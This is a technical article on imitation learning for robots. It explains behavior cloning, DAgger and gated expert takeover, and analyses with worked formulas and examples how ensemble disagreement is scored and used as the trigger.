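# Ensemble disagreement as a trigger for expert takeover in imitation learning

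## Cloned policies, unfamiliar states and handing control to an expert

Imitation learning trains a robot, or another agent that acts step by step, from examples of an expert doing the task. The expert may be a person at a steering wheel or a program with information that the robot lacks. Training produces a policy, called the learner, that maps the robot's observations to actions. Learners tend to do well in situations that the expert demonstrated and badly elsewhere, so several methods allow a takeover, in which the expert takes control from the learner during a run. Ensemble disagreement is one way to decide when this should happen. Engineers train several policies (an ensemble) on the same demonstrations, measure how much the policies' actions differ in the current state, and call the expert when the difference exceeds a set threshold. The method assumes that the policies will agree where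 the demonstrations determine the right action and diverge where they do not.

### Behavior cloning and distribution shift

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. While the expert performs the task, a recorder stores what the robot's sensors register at each moment, e.g. a camera image, together with the action the expert took, e.g. a steering angle. Training then adjusts the learner until its actions come close to the recorded ones. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, minimize the mean squared error:

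L(π) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖π(sₙ) − eₙ‖²

Here N is the number of recorded states, sₙ is the observation in the n-th state, eₙ is the expert's action there, and π(sₙ) is the learner's. Because the error is squared, a steering error twice as large counts four times as much. The sum covers only recorded states, all of which the expert reached. A learner can therefore have a very small loss and still behave unpredictably one meter to the left of where the expert always drove.

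Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how this problem arose around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at up to 20 miles per hour. The human driver kept to the middle of the road during training, so the data contained no examples of steering back from the edge, which the network would need as soon as it strayed. To supply them, Pomerleau made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each camera image, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 meters off its line or pointing up to 6 degrees off course, and computed the steering direction that would bring it back. This worked because he knew the camera's position relative to the ground and had a simple model of steering, both of which are usually unavailable for a robot arm working among loose objects.

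The mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner visits is called distribution shift, and it tends to grow during a run. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in states of the kind the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, a single error puts the learner in a state it has no training for, and it keeps making errors until the end, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and one error in 1,000 familiar states, the bound is 10 mistakes per run. If errors had no effect on later states, the expected number would be 0.1.

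Later theory suggests that the problem is milder when actions are discrete, such as a choice among a few buttons, and can be worse when they are continuous, such as steering angles or joint motions. For discrete actions, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the loss function can remove the adverse dependence on task length. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the physical system is stable. It also offers preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid this growth, and finds that expert data with good coverage avoids it.

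Additional ordinary demonstrations often fail to cover the unfamiliar states a cloned policy reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. Adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and included no examples of recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned character often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away, so the data contained no examples of what to do when standing right up against one.

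### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's actions in the states the learner itself reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and behavior cloning on these recordings yields a first learner.
2. A mixture of learner and expert performs the task again. At each step a random draw selects the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
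3. The expert states the right action for every state that the run visited, including those where the learner acted.
4. The new pairs of state and action join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection yields the next learner. The loop then returns to step 2, usually with a smaller β.

After the last round, the engineers keep whichever learner does best in validation. In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 from then on, so the learner has full control after the first round. On the kart track, this version produced a controller that never fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In the Mario game, halving β each round did slightly better than dropping it to 0 at once (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long). Ross and colleagues suggest that an early learner left to itself spends much of its time stuck in one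 place, so the expert ends up labeling the same situation repeatedly.

In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether DAgger does better simply because it collects more labels. They used a simulated robot that pushes objects aside to grasp a target, and gave each learner 26,373 labels. The learner trained with labels on states it had visited itself succeeded in 87.8% of cases, against 66.7% for the learner trained only on states the expert had visited. The expert was a program that knew where every object was, so it could label any number of states without tiring, and nothing broke when the learner failed.

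The strength of DAgger's guarantee also depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. The leading term in the bound on the learner's extra cost over the expert is uTε, where ε is now the error that the best available policy would make on the states collected across all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behavior cloning.

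### What a gate adds

Letting the learner act exposes it to states missing from the demonstrations, but some of those states are dangerous. Super Tux Kart puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but a real car or robot arm gets no such reset. DAgger also chooses at random whether the expert or the learner acts, regardless of the situation. As Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger*, the learner acts with probability 1 − β even when it proposes a highly unsafe action.

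Human experts also have difficulty with the loop. A person who must give the right steering angle while not controlling the car gets no feedback from her own actions and labels poorly, and Zhang and Cho add that the constant work soon exhausts her. Handing real control back and forth at every step is not obviously better. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to constant switching between the expert's and the policy's actions, which causes oscillations that make it hard for the expert to give useful corrections.

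A gate replaces the random draw with a rule that decides, at each step, whether the learner or the expert acts. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes human-gated methods as those in which the supervisor watches the robot continuously and takes over when she judges it necessary. This becomes impractical when a few people must supervise many robots. In robot-gated methods, an automatic rule requests the takeover, so the supervisor can do other work, but the safety of the run depends on how good the rule is.

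The most obvious rule is to compare the learner's action with the expert's. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger computes the discrepancy ‖π(s) − e(s)‖², the squared distance between the learner's action π(s) and the expert's action e(s) in state s, and lets the learner act only if this does not exceed a threshold τ. Little can go wrong if the learner does nearly what the expert would have done.

Applied literally, the rule needs the expert's action at every step, so she has to pay attention all the time and the gate saves her no work. Zhang and Cho trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the learner's internal activations whether the discrepancy would exceed τ, without consulting the expert. They chose τ so that the rule marked roughly a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe. During data collection, the expert drove whenever the safety policy predicted too large a discrepancy,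 and only those states went into the new training data.

They tested the method in TORCS, a car racing simulator, on three tracks held out from training. A learner trained by behavior cloning alone completed its laps perfectly when the safety policy could hand over to the expert, and the expert drove for 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. That share fell as training continued, and after the third round the learner drove perfectly without help. The expert was again a program with direct access to the positions and speeds of the other cars, so the test gives little evidence of how a human driver would cope with the requests.

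The safety policy may also be unreliable, since it is another network trained on a limited set of states, at first only those from laps that the expert drove. Zhang and Cho argue that it should generalize better than the learner to unseen states, because it has additional training examples and because a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the road is crowded, is simpler than choosing a steering angle. The results on the held-out tracks are consistent with that, though those tracks came from the same simulator. In a state unlike anything in either dataset, the prediction that the learner is safe is as much a guess as the learner's steering.

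Menda and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the discrepancy is known perfectly. A deviation from the expert that is harmless in open space can be fatal next to a wall, so a single value of τ will be too strict in open space and too lax near the wall.

A gate that has to decide before the expert acts must therefore base its signal on the learner and its inputs alone. A single network trained on squared error helps little, because it outputs one action for every input, such as a steering angle for a road, with no indication of whether its training data covered that input. Several networks trained on the same demonstrations can at least be compared. EnsembleDAgger adds the spread of their actions to the discrepancy rule, and ThriftyDAgger pairs that spread with an estimate of the risk of failing the task. Disagreement is still a standard signal, and *TimelyDAgger*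 (2026) lists it alongside learned safety classifiers and newer signals taken from the training loss of generative policies.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether a high score should bring in the expert depends on why the right action is uncertain. For example, a driver whose commute is recorded over one summer might sometimes brake and sometimes drive on when a traffic light turns amber at a certain distance. More summer recordings would give a learner a better estimate of how often she brakes, but it still couldn't predict with certainty what she will do next time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the expert's own behavior. The recordings also contain no snow, so the learner has no basis for choosing how early to brake for the same light on a snow-covered road. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a few weeks of winter recordings would reduce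 it.

A takeover on the snowy road protects the car and produces the data that the learner lacks. At the ordinary amber light in July, it mostly takes up the driver's time, since either choice was acceptable and one more example changes little. A gate should therefore respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty as far as possible. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) credits Celemin and Kober with making this distinction in interactive learning, separating a lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the demonstrations when deciding whether to ask a person for feedback.

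### Query by committee

Disagreement was used as a reason to consult a teacher before it was used in robotics. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied learners that can choose which example a teacher labels next. They trained a committee of "students" on the same data and picked an input that half the committee classified as positive and half as negative. Whatever the teacher answers, about half of the rules still compatible with the data are eliminated, so with a large committee each question yields close to one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. In their two toy problems, one of them a game of guessing a number from the answers "higher" and "lower", the error fell exponentially with the number of questions, but much more slowly when inputs were chosen at random. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992), Freund, Seung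 and colleagues showed that two members are enough for the exponential decrease, provided that the information gained per question stays above some positive minimum. These results assume a teacher who never contradicts herself, which excludes aleatoric uncertainty. Seung and colleagues also drew each student at random from all the rules that fit the data, and ordinary training of a handful of neural networks does not ensure such a sample.

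## Why cloned policies disagree where they have no data

Engineers build an ensemble by running behavior cloning several times on the same demonstrations and changing something random between runs. Every run minimizes the same loss, so in the recorded states the members' actions are close to the expert's and therefore to each other's. In other states, a member's action depends on what was randomized and on assumptions built into the model, such as the kinds of curve it can fit. The members share those assumptions, so only the randomness can make them disagree.

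### Random starting weights and resampled demonstrations

A neural network begins training with random weights, and its loss usually has many local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Networks that start with different weights tend to finish in different minima. Engineers can also give each ensemble member its own training set with the bootstrap (or bagging), drawing N examples at random, with replacement, from the N recorded ones. The probability that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples.

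Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every network on the full data and found that random starting weights and a random order of examples were enough for good results. Training on bootstrap samples instead made the results worse, probably because deep networks do better with more data. "Deep ensemble" now usually refers to their method. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), for example, defines it as several models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

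Imitation learning has no standard way to make ensemble members differ. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* trains five members from different starting weights and on different bootstrap samples. The learner stops training once its error on held-out data stops improving, but the ensemble members all train for 2,000 passes through the data so that they fit the demonstrations closely and still extrapolate differently.

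The bootstrap also creates disagreement in states that the demonstrations cover only once. Suppose a single recorded example shows the expert steering back from the edge of the road. All five members receive that example with probability 0.63⁵, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, at least one member must extrapolate from other examples. A takeover request may be reasonable, since one example is little evidence, but training without the example also makes that member's policy worse.

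### The straight-line case

A model with only two adjustable numbers shows where disagreement comes from. Let the state be a single number x and the action another, and let each member be a straight line fitted by least squares. The expert gives 11 demonstrations, evenly spaced from x = 0 to x = 1, and her actions vary randomly around a true straight line with standard deviation s = 0.1. If she repeated the whole set of demonstrations many times, the fitted lines would differ a little, and the variance of their height at x would be

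Var(x) = s² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n = 11 is the number of demonstrations, x̄ = 0.5 is their mean position, and Sxx = 1.1 is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. Bootstrap samples simulate such repetitions, so the variance among the bootstrapped lines roughly equals this variance.

| State x | Variance of the fitted line | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (middle of the data) | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
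| 1 (edge of the data) | 0.0032 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.24 |

The fitted lines all pass close to the middle of the data, with slightly different slopes. These differences hardly matter at x = 0.5, but at x = 3 they spread the lines well apart, and the variance is more than 60 times as large as in the middle. A takeover gate relies on this growth in variance away from the data.

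Random starting weights would not make least-squares lines fitted to the same data disagree, because the data have a single best-fitting line and training reaches it from any start. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore recommend the bootstrap for such models and random starts for networks with many minima.

If the expert's actions lie exactly on a line (s = 0), any two distinct demonstrations determine that line. Every bootstrap sample then yields the same line, and the variance is zero at x = 3 and at x = 3,000. If the expert would have turned sharply beyond x = 1, all the members are wrong by the same amount and the gate does not call the expert. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes the same weakness in agents that learn from rewards. If every reward so far has been zero, a bootstrapped ensemble may learn to predict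 zero for all states, including those the agent has never visited.

Adding demonstrations from the same interval has a similar effect. With 1,100 of them spread evenly, and s back at 0.1, the variance at x = 3 falls to about 0.0007. That is less than the variance in the middle of the original 11, although nobody has demonstrated anything beyond x = 1. The agreement is justified if the expert really follows a straight line, but otherwise the extra data only makes the members agree more closely on a wrong action. Disagreement far from the data therefore requires either noise in the demonstrations or members that can extrapolate differently.

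### What a network keeps from its random start

Neural networks have that freedom even when the demonstrations contain no noise. For extremely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, there is an exact formula, which He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use to analyze ensembles:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

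X stands for the training states and Y for the expert's actions in them. The function f₀ is the untrained network, with its random initial weights. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on state x′ changes the output at state x. The last bracket is the untrained network's error on the demonstrations, and the two factors before it determine how correcting that error changes the output at other states.

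At a training state, the correction from training cancels each member's initial error exactly, so every member outputs the expert's action. At a state only weakly linked to the training states, the correction is small, so each member's output stays near its initial value f₀(x), which is random and differs between members.

The formula also splits into a part that all members share, Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y, and a remainder that depends on each member's random start. The expert's actions Y appear only in the shared part, so in this idealized case disagreement depends on which states she visited but not on how consistently she acted there. In the straight-line case, however, the bootstrap variance grew with s². This is a reason to prefer random starts to the bootstrap if the gate is supposed to ignore aleatoric uncertainty, though real networks are not infinitely wide and are not always trained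 to an exact fit.

The size of the remaining disagreement is partly arbitrary. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that when ensemble members fit a fixed data set exactly, their variance is α²‖P x‖². Here α is the scale of the random starting weights and P x is the part of the input x that lies in directions absent from the training data. Training never adjusts the weights in those directions, so they keep their starting values. The variance is zero for inputs with no such part, but halving α divides it by four everywhere else, even with the same demonstrations. A raw score of 0.02 therefore means little until engineers have compared it with scores in known states.

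Young also challenges the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove. In his example, a hidden coin flip determines the right answer in region 1, but all the training data comes from region 0, where the coin has no effect. A single example from region 1 would remove the uncertainty there, while a million more from region 0 would not reduce it. Similarly, more summer driving recordings without snow would not reduce uncertainty about how to drive in snow.

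Separate training does not guarantee disagreement either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained graph networks, which process data about linked objects, converge to very similar functions. They continued to agree on shifted data where their errors grew. Graph networks tend to smooth values across neighboring objects, which limits their disagreement, so the result may not carry over to the image networks common in robotics.

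### Comparison with a Gaussian process

Menda and colleagues justify the use of an ensemble by its resemblance to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which fixes how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. Conditioning on the data then gives a mean prediction and a variance for every input. For noise-free data the variance is

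k(x, x) − k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x)

which is zero at the data and grows as the input becomes less related to it. This is close to what a gate needs, but the calculation becomes expensive with large data sets and high-dimensional inputs such as images.

In an appendix, Menda and colleagues compared several cheaper substitutes on a toy problem. The target function was sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(4πx), a slow wave with a smaller, faster ripple on top, and each method had to learn it from eight noise-free samples. They tried four models:

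- A Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel served as the reference.
- A "vanilla" ensemble had ten networks, each trained on squared error for 300 passes through the data.
- A second ensemble of ten networks had two outputs per network, a mean and a variance, and trained for 2,400 passes on a loss that rewards accurate variances. This is the version that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues advocate.
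- A single network used dropout, which switches off random units, during prediction as well as training. Its spread over repeated predictions served as the uncertainty.

They plotted each model's mean and standard deviation from x = −1.5 to 1.5 and judged that the two ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process. The vanilla ensemble needed an eighth of the training passes, so they used it in their robot experiments.

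This is weak evidence for a safety mechanism. Similarity was judged by eye, on one function of one variable. Every model's standard deviations were also rescaled to add up to the same total as the Gaussian process's, so the plots compare only the shape of the uncertainty and cannot show whether an ensemble's spread is too small overall. The paper acknowledges that its noiseless data also hides the possible benefits of the other two methods.

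Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that, on 20 noisy samples of a cubic curve, the spread of a vanilla ensemble of networks trained on squared error gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that learned their own variance. But they wanted the total uncertainty of a prediction, including noise in the data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that, for networks that predict both a mean and a variance, the average of the predicted variances represents the aleatoric part and the variance of the predicted means represents the epistemic part. A takeover gate mainly needs the epistemic part, which the vanilla ensemble estimates directly, so their criticism matters less here.

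Later theory weakens the analogy between ensembles and Gaussian processes. He et al. explain that a standard ensemble trained on squared error does not reproduce the variance of any Gaussian process conditioned on the data, even with infinitely wide networks. One kernel describes the untrained networks and another describes how training on one input changes predictions for others, but the conditioning formula requires the same kernel for both. Adding a fixed random function to each member corrects the mismatch, and in the infinite-width limit the modified ensemble is at least as uncertain as the standard one in every state. In a toy problem with two clusters of data, the standard ensemble was overconfident away from the clusters. On flight-delay records, the modified ensemble did slightly worse than the standard one on flights from about the same period as the training data, but better on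 flights further from that period. On a harder image task there was no clear difference.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a simplified network in which only the last layer learns and the earlier layers stay random. They find that if the network has more random features than training examples, the variance among ensemble members equals the expected squared difference between one member and an infinitely wide version of the same model. High disagreement in this case means that a larger network would probably answer differently, which is not the same as a lack of data.

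If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, this variance is a constant multiple of the Gaussian-process variance. That would be enough for a gate, because engineers set the threshold themselves and the score only has to rank states correctly. With more realistic features, the multiple can vary between states, so the ranking can be wrong. In an experiment with six training points and 200 features of a common type, the two variances differed substantially across the input range. Dern and colleagues advise caution in safety-critical uses.

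Deep ensembles have stronger empirical than theoretical support. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes them as the de facto gold standard. They outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, including at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated. These benchmarks score predictions on fixed test sets, whereas a gate has to work in whatever states the learner's errors lead to.

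### When agreement can be trusted

A gate relies on members disagreeing in novel states, and also on the learner's action being safe to execute when they agree. If the candidate policies include the expert's own, any action they all choose is the expert's action, and therefore right. This holds in novel states as well as familiar ones because it doesn't depend on the data. It also explains the noise-free line, where the shared action at x = 3,000 is correct if the expert's policy is a straight line, but otherwise the agreement is no evidence that the action is right.

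*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this argument into an algorithm for an expert who may act randomly. One surprising action from such an expert cannot rule out a candidate, so the algorithm assigns each candidate a probability.

1. The learner starts with a list of candidate policies, finite or countably infinite, and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the expert acts, Bayes' rule raises the weight of candidates that gave her action a high probability and lowers the others.
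2. The learner ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. With weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, it keeps the top two.
3. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 if the kept candidates disagree. With the remaining probability, the expert acts.

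Suppose three kept candidates give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to braking at an amber light, and the remaining probability to driving on. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability any candidate gives it, so it brakes with probability 0.3, drives on with probability 0.1, and calls the expert with the remaining probability of 0.6. If all three candidates give braking a probability of 0.6, the learner brakes with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.4, and never calls. An expert who acts inconsistently therefore doesn't trigger calls, as long as the candidates agree on how likely she is to take each action.

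Cohen and colleagues prove that if the expert's policy has prior weight w, it stays among the candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that calls to the expert become rarer over time, and that events very unlikely under the expert remain unlikely under the learner. Their guarantees don't require resets between runs, whereas the DAgger guarantee assumes that the learner can restart the task.

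The algorithm was tested on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients, with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs, the learner called the expert on an average of 487 out of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The proven bound is far looser. It limits the sum of the cubed call probabilities, and with equal prior weights that limit is about 10⁵⁰ in this example, too large to rule out any outcome in practice.

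All of these results assume realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many real settings, and an ensemble of five networks falls even further short of it. A large network could perhaps imitate the expert everywhere with the right weights, but the candidates are only the five networks that training happened to produce. The gate's comparison leaves out countless other networks that fit the demonstrations equally well.

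Random sampling could partly make up for this. Suppose the five members and the expert's policy were all independent draws from the same distribution over policies, and the state allowed two actions. The members would then all choose the same wrong action at most 6.7% of the time, however the distribution splits between the two actions. Trained networks do not meet this condition. Even infinitely wide ones are not samples from the relevant Bayesian distribution, as He and colleagues showed. The members also share an architecture, a loss and a data set, so they can easily make the same mistake.

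A weaker version of the argument still holds. If the members' actions in a state are all within a distance d of each other, and at least one is within δ of the expert's action, then all of them are within d + δ of the expert's action. The disagreement score estimates d, but comparing the members with each other cannot estimate δ.

This δ can be large when the expert has information that the learner lacks, as Zhang and Cho's expert did. If a truck hides a braking car from the camera, an expert who knows about the car slows down, and no policy based on the image alone could match her. Five networks trained on many images of trucks on open roads may well all predict the same action, which is to keep driving.

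## Turning disagreement into a single number

A gate compares one number with a threshold. If a robot arm takes six motion commands and one gripper command, an ensemble of five policies outputs 35 numbers at every step, so engineers have to choose a formula that reduces them to one. Each formula gives some kinds of disagreement more weight than others.

Let K be the number of members, d the number of components in an action (steering, gripper and so on), and aₖᵢ component i of member k's action. The members' average for that component is āᵢ, and its variance across the members is

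Vᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (aₖᵢ − āᵢ)²

If the learner controls only one quantity, Vᵢ can serve directly as the score. The pendulum experiment of Menda and colleagues is an example, since its only action is a torque. There is no agreed formula for actions with several components.

### Formulas for continuous actions

Hoque and colleagues take the variance of each component and average over the components:

Novelty = (1/d) Σᵢ Vᵢ

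Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, collect the variances in a list and use the length of that list as a vector:

Doubt = √(V₁² + V₂² + … + V_d²)

The score is never smaller than the largest single variance and never larger than the sum of the variances, so the component with the most disagreement tends to dominate. In this method, a person decides when to take over during training, and the score later indicates where the finished policy is likely to do badly.

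*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) adapts EnsembleDAgger to tasks where the robot is in constant motion, such as scooping up balls with a net mounted on a four-legged robot. It compares the standard deviation √Vᵢ with a limit σ̄. The limit is a single symbol, but the training rule treats each action component separately, which suggests that the learner may act only if every component stays within the limit. Engineers could just as well give each component its own limit.

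Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, compare their own gate with one based on ensemble disagreement. The ensemble has three separately trained policies. One of them controls a robot arm that pushes a cube along a shelf, and the other two serve only for comparison. The score is the mean squared distance between pairs of members:

D = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σₖ₍ₗ ‖aₖ − aₗ‖², where the sum runs over all pairs with k < l

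The distance covers only the six motion components, not the gripper. The components are first normalized with fixed statistics from the initial behavior cloning.

The last formula comes from disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL), in which the learner practices without an expert and receives a reward for staying where an ensemble of cloned policies agrees. For continuous actions, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* uses aᵀΣa. Here a is the action that the learner has chosen, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the members' actions, with the variances Vᵢ on its diagonal and the covariances between components elsewhere. With two components the formula becomes

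a₁²Σ₁₁ + 2a₁a₂Σ₁₂ + a₂²Σ₂₂

This score is the variance of the members' actions along the direction of a, multiplied by the squared length of a. Unlike the other four scores, it depends on the action the learner is about to take as well as on the state.

### Pairwise distance is a variance in disguise

The formulas of Heo and Hoque look different but measure almost the same thing. For a single component, write the difference between two members as (aₖ − ā) − (aₗ − ā), square it, and add up over all ordered pairs. The cross terms cancel, because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves 2K Σₖ (aₖ − ā)². Each pair appears twice in this sum, so the total over distinct pairs is K Σₖ (aₖ − ā)². Dividing by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, gives

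2/(K − 1) × Σₖ (aₖ − ā)²

This is twice the unbiased variance, which divides by K − 1 instead of K. The mean pairwise squared distance is therefore twice the sum of the unbiased variances over all components. With three members and six components, it is 18 times the average of the Vᵢ. If both scores use the same components on the same scale, they rank all states identically, and multiplying a threshold on the average Vᵢ by 18 gives the equivalent threshold on the pairwise distance. Heo and colleagues' threshold for the lower shelf, 1.11, corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.30 normalized units per component.

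The choice between dividing by K and K − 1 matters only if the number of members changes. Dividing by K makes the variance too small on average, by a third with three members and by a tenth with ten, so a threshold tuned on three members would be too low for ten. Dividing by K − 1 removes this bias, although any variance estimated from a few members is noisy.

### One dissenting gripper

Suppose five members each output a steering command and a gripper command, both on a scale from −1 to 1, where a gripper command of 1 means closed. The steering commands are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.50, with an average of 0.20 and a variance of 0.025. Four members keep the gripper closed and the fifth opens it (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), so the gripper variance is 0.64. The table compares this state with one that has the same steering commands but in which all five members keep the gripper closed. In aᵀΣa, a is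 the members' average action.

| Score | All grippers closed | One gripper open |
|---|---|---|
| Variance averaged over components | 0.0125 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of steering, of gripper | 0.16, 0 | 0.16, 0.80 |
| Length of the list of variances | 0.025 | 0.64 |
| Mean pairwise squared distance without gripper | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| aᵀΣa | 0.001 | 0.20 |

The gripper accounts for 96% of the average variance in the second state. With five members, the variance of a command that is either 1 or −1 can only be 0, 0.64 or 0.96, so a single dissenting member produces two thirds of the maximum. To keep one member's disagreement about the gripper from triggering a request, engineers would have to set the threshold on the average above 0.32. The gate would then make no request if four members steered fully left and the fifth fully right, as long as all five agreed on the gripper.

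Whether one member's disagreement justifies a request to the expert depends on the task. If the arm is holding a glass above a stone floor, the expert would probably want to know that one of five policies would let go. If the glass is already on the table and one member opens the gripper a few steps before the others, the request is a false alarm. Leaving the gripper out of the score, as Heo and colleagues do, removes such alarms, but the score then stays the same even if three of the five members would drop the glass. Separate limits for the gripper and the rest of the action avoid both problems but add another threshold to set.

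Averaging the variance across action components can also hide a large disagreement about one of them. Consider a two-armed robot with 14 action components. In one state, the ensemble members disagree about a single wrist joint, which has a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.30), while the other 13 components each have a variance of 0.001. The average is 0.0074. In another state, every component has a variance of 0.008 (a standard deviation of only 0.09), so the average is 0.008. The second state scores higher even though the disagreement there is mild. The formula in HG-DAgger gives the opposite ranking, with 0.09 for the first state and 0.03 for the second.

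A separate limit for each component would also catch disagreement about the wrist, but it gives the gate more chances to fire needlessly. If each of 14 components exceeds its limit by chance in 1% of steps, independently of the others, at least one does so in 13% of steps. The components of a real arm are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Wider limits would lower it further but make the gate less sensitive to disagreement in any single component.

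### Putting components on the same scale

Adding or averaging the variances of an action's components can mix quantities with different units. The learner in HG-DAgger drives a car by issuing a steering angle and a speed. Suppose the ensemble members' steering angles have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and their speeds a standard deviation of 0.5 meters per second. With steering in radians, the variances are 0.01 for steering and 0.25 for speed, so speed dominates the sum or average. With steering in degrees, the steering variance is about 33, and speed hardly matters.

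Normalizing each component with statistics from the demonstrations removes this dependence on units, but it can exaggerate small differences. If engineers divide by the standard deviation of the expert's commands, and the expert almost never rotated the wrist, a tiny difference between members in wrist rotation becomes large. Keeping the statistics fixed, as Heo and colleagues do, at least prevents the score's meaning from changing when new demonstrations arrive.

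Kobayashi points out that even with normalized actions, the typical size of the disagreement is unknown, so a limit chosen in advance tends to be wrong. He therefore changes the training to fit the limit. He adds a penalty to the ordinary imitation loss that pushes each component of every member's action to within σ̄ of the expert's in the training states. A second condition keeps the members from all matching the expert perfectly, which would leave no spread to measure.

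If training satisfies the first condition, the score in a training state cannot exceed σ̄. The standard deviation measures the members' distance from their own average, which is never greater than their root-mean-square distance from any other point, including the expert's action. A score above σ̄ therefore means that the members have not learned that state properly. A score below σ̄ in a novel state does not guarantee that they have learned it, because the penalty applies only where there are demonstrations.

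### When the chosen action is close to zero

Unlike the other scores, aᵀΣa can be zero even when the ensemble members disagree. Suppose five members see an obstacle ahead and steer −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The variance is 0.08, but the chosen action is the average, 0, which means driving straight at the obstacle. Because aᵀΣa multiplies the variance by the square of the chosen action, the score is zero. The same variance would give a score of 0.02 if the chosen action were 0.5, and 0.08 if it were 1.

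When actions have more than one component, large ones can also hide disagreement. In the driving study that uses this formula, the second component combines throttle and brake. If the learner chooses full throttle and no steering, a = (0, 1), the score reduces to the variance of the throttle, so disagreement about steering has no effect on it.

The study uses the raw action, so the score depends on the action's size as well as its direction. Dividing a by its length would remove the dependence on size, but it would not help with the full-throttle case and would leave the score undefined when the action is zero. DRIL uses the score as part of a reward rather than as a gate, so a learner could earn that reward by choosing smaller actions without returning to familiar states. An engineer who wants a takeover trigger has little reason to prefer aᵀΣa to the plain variances.

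### Discrete actions

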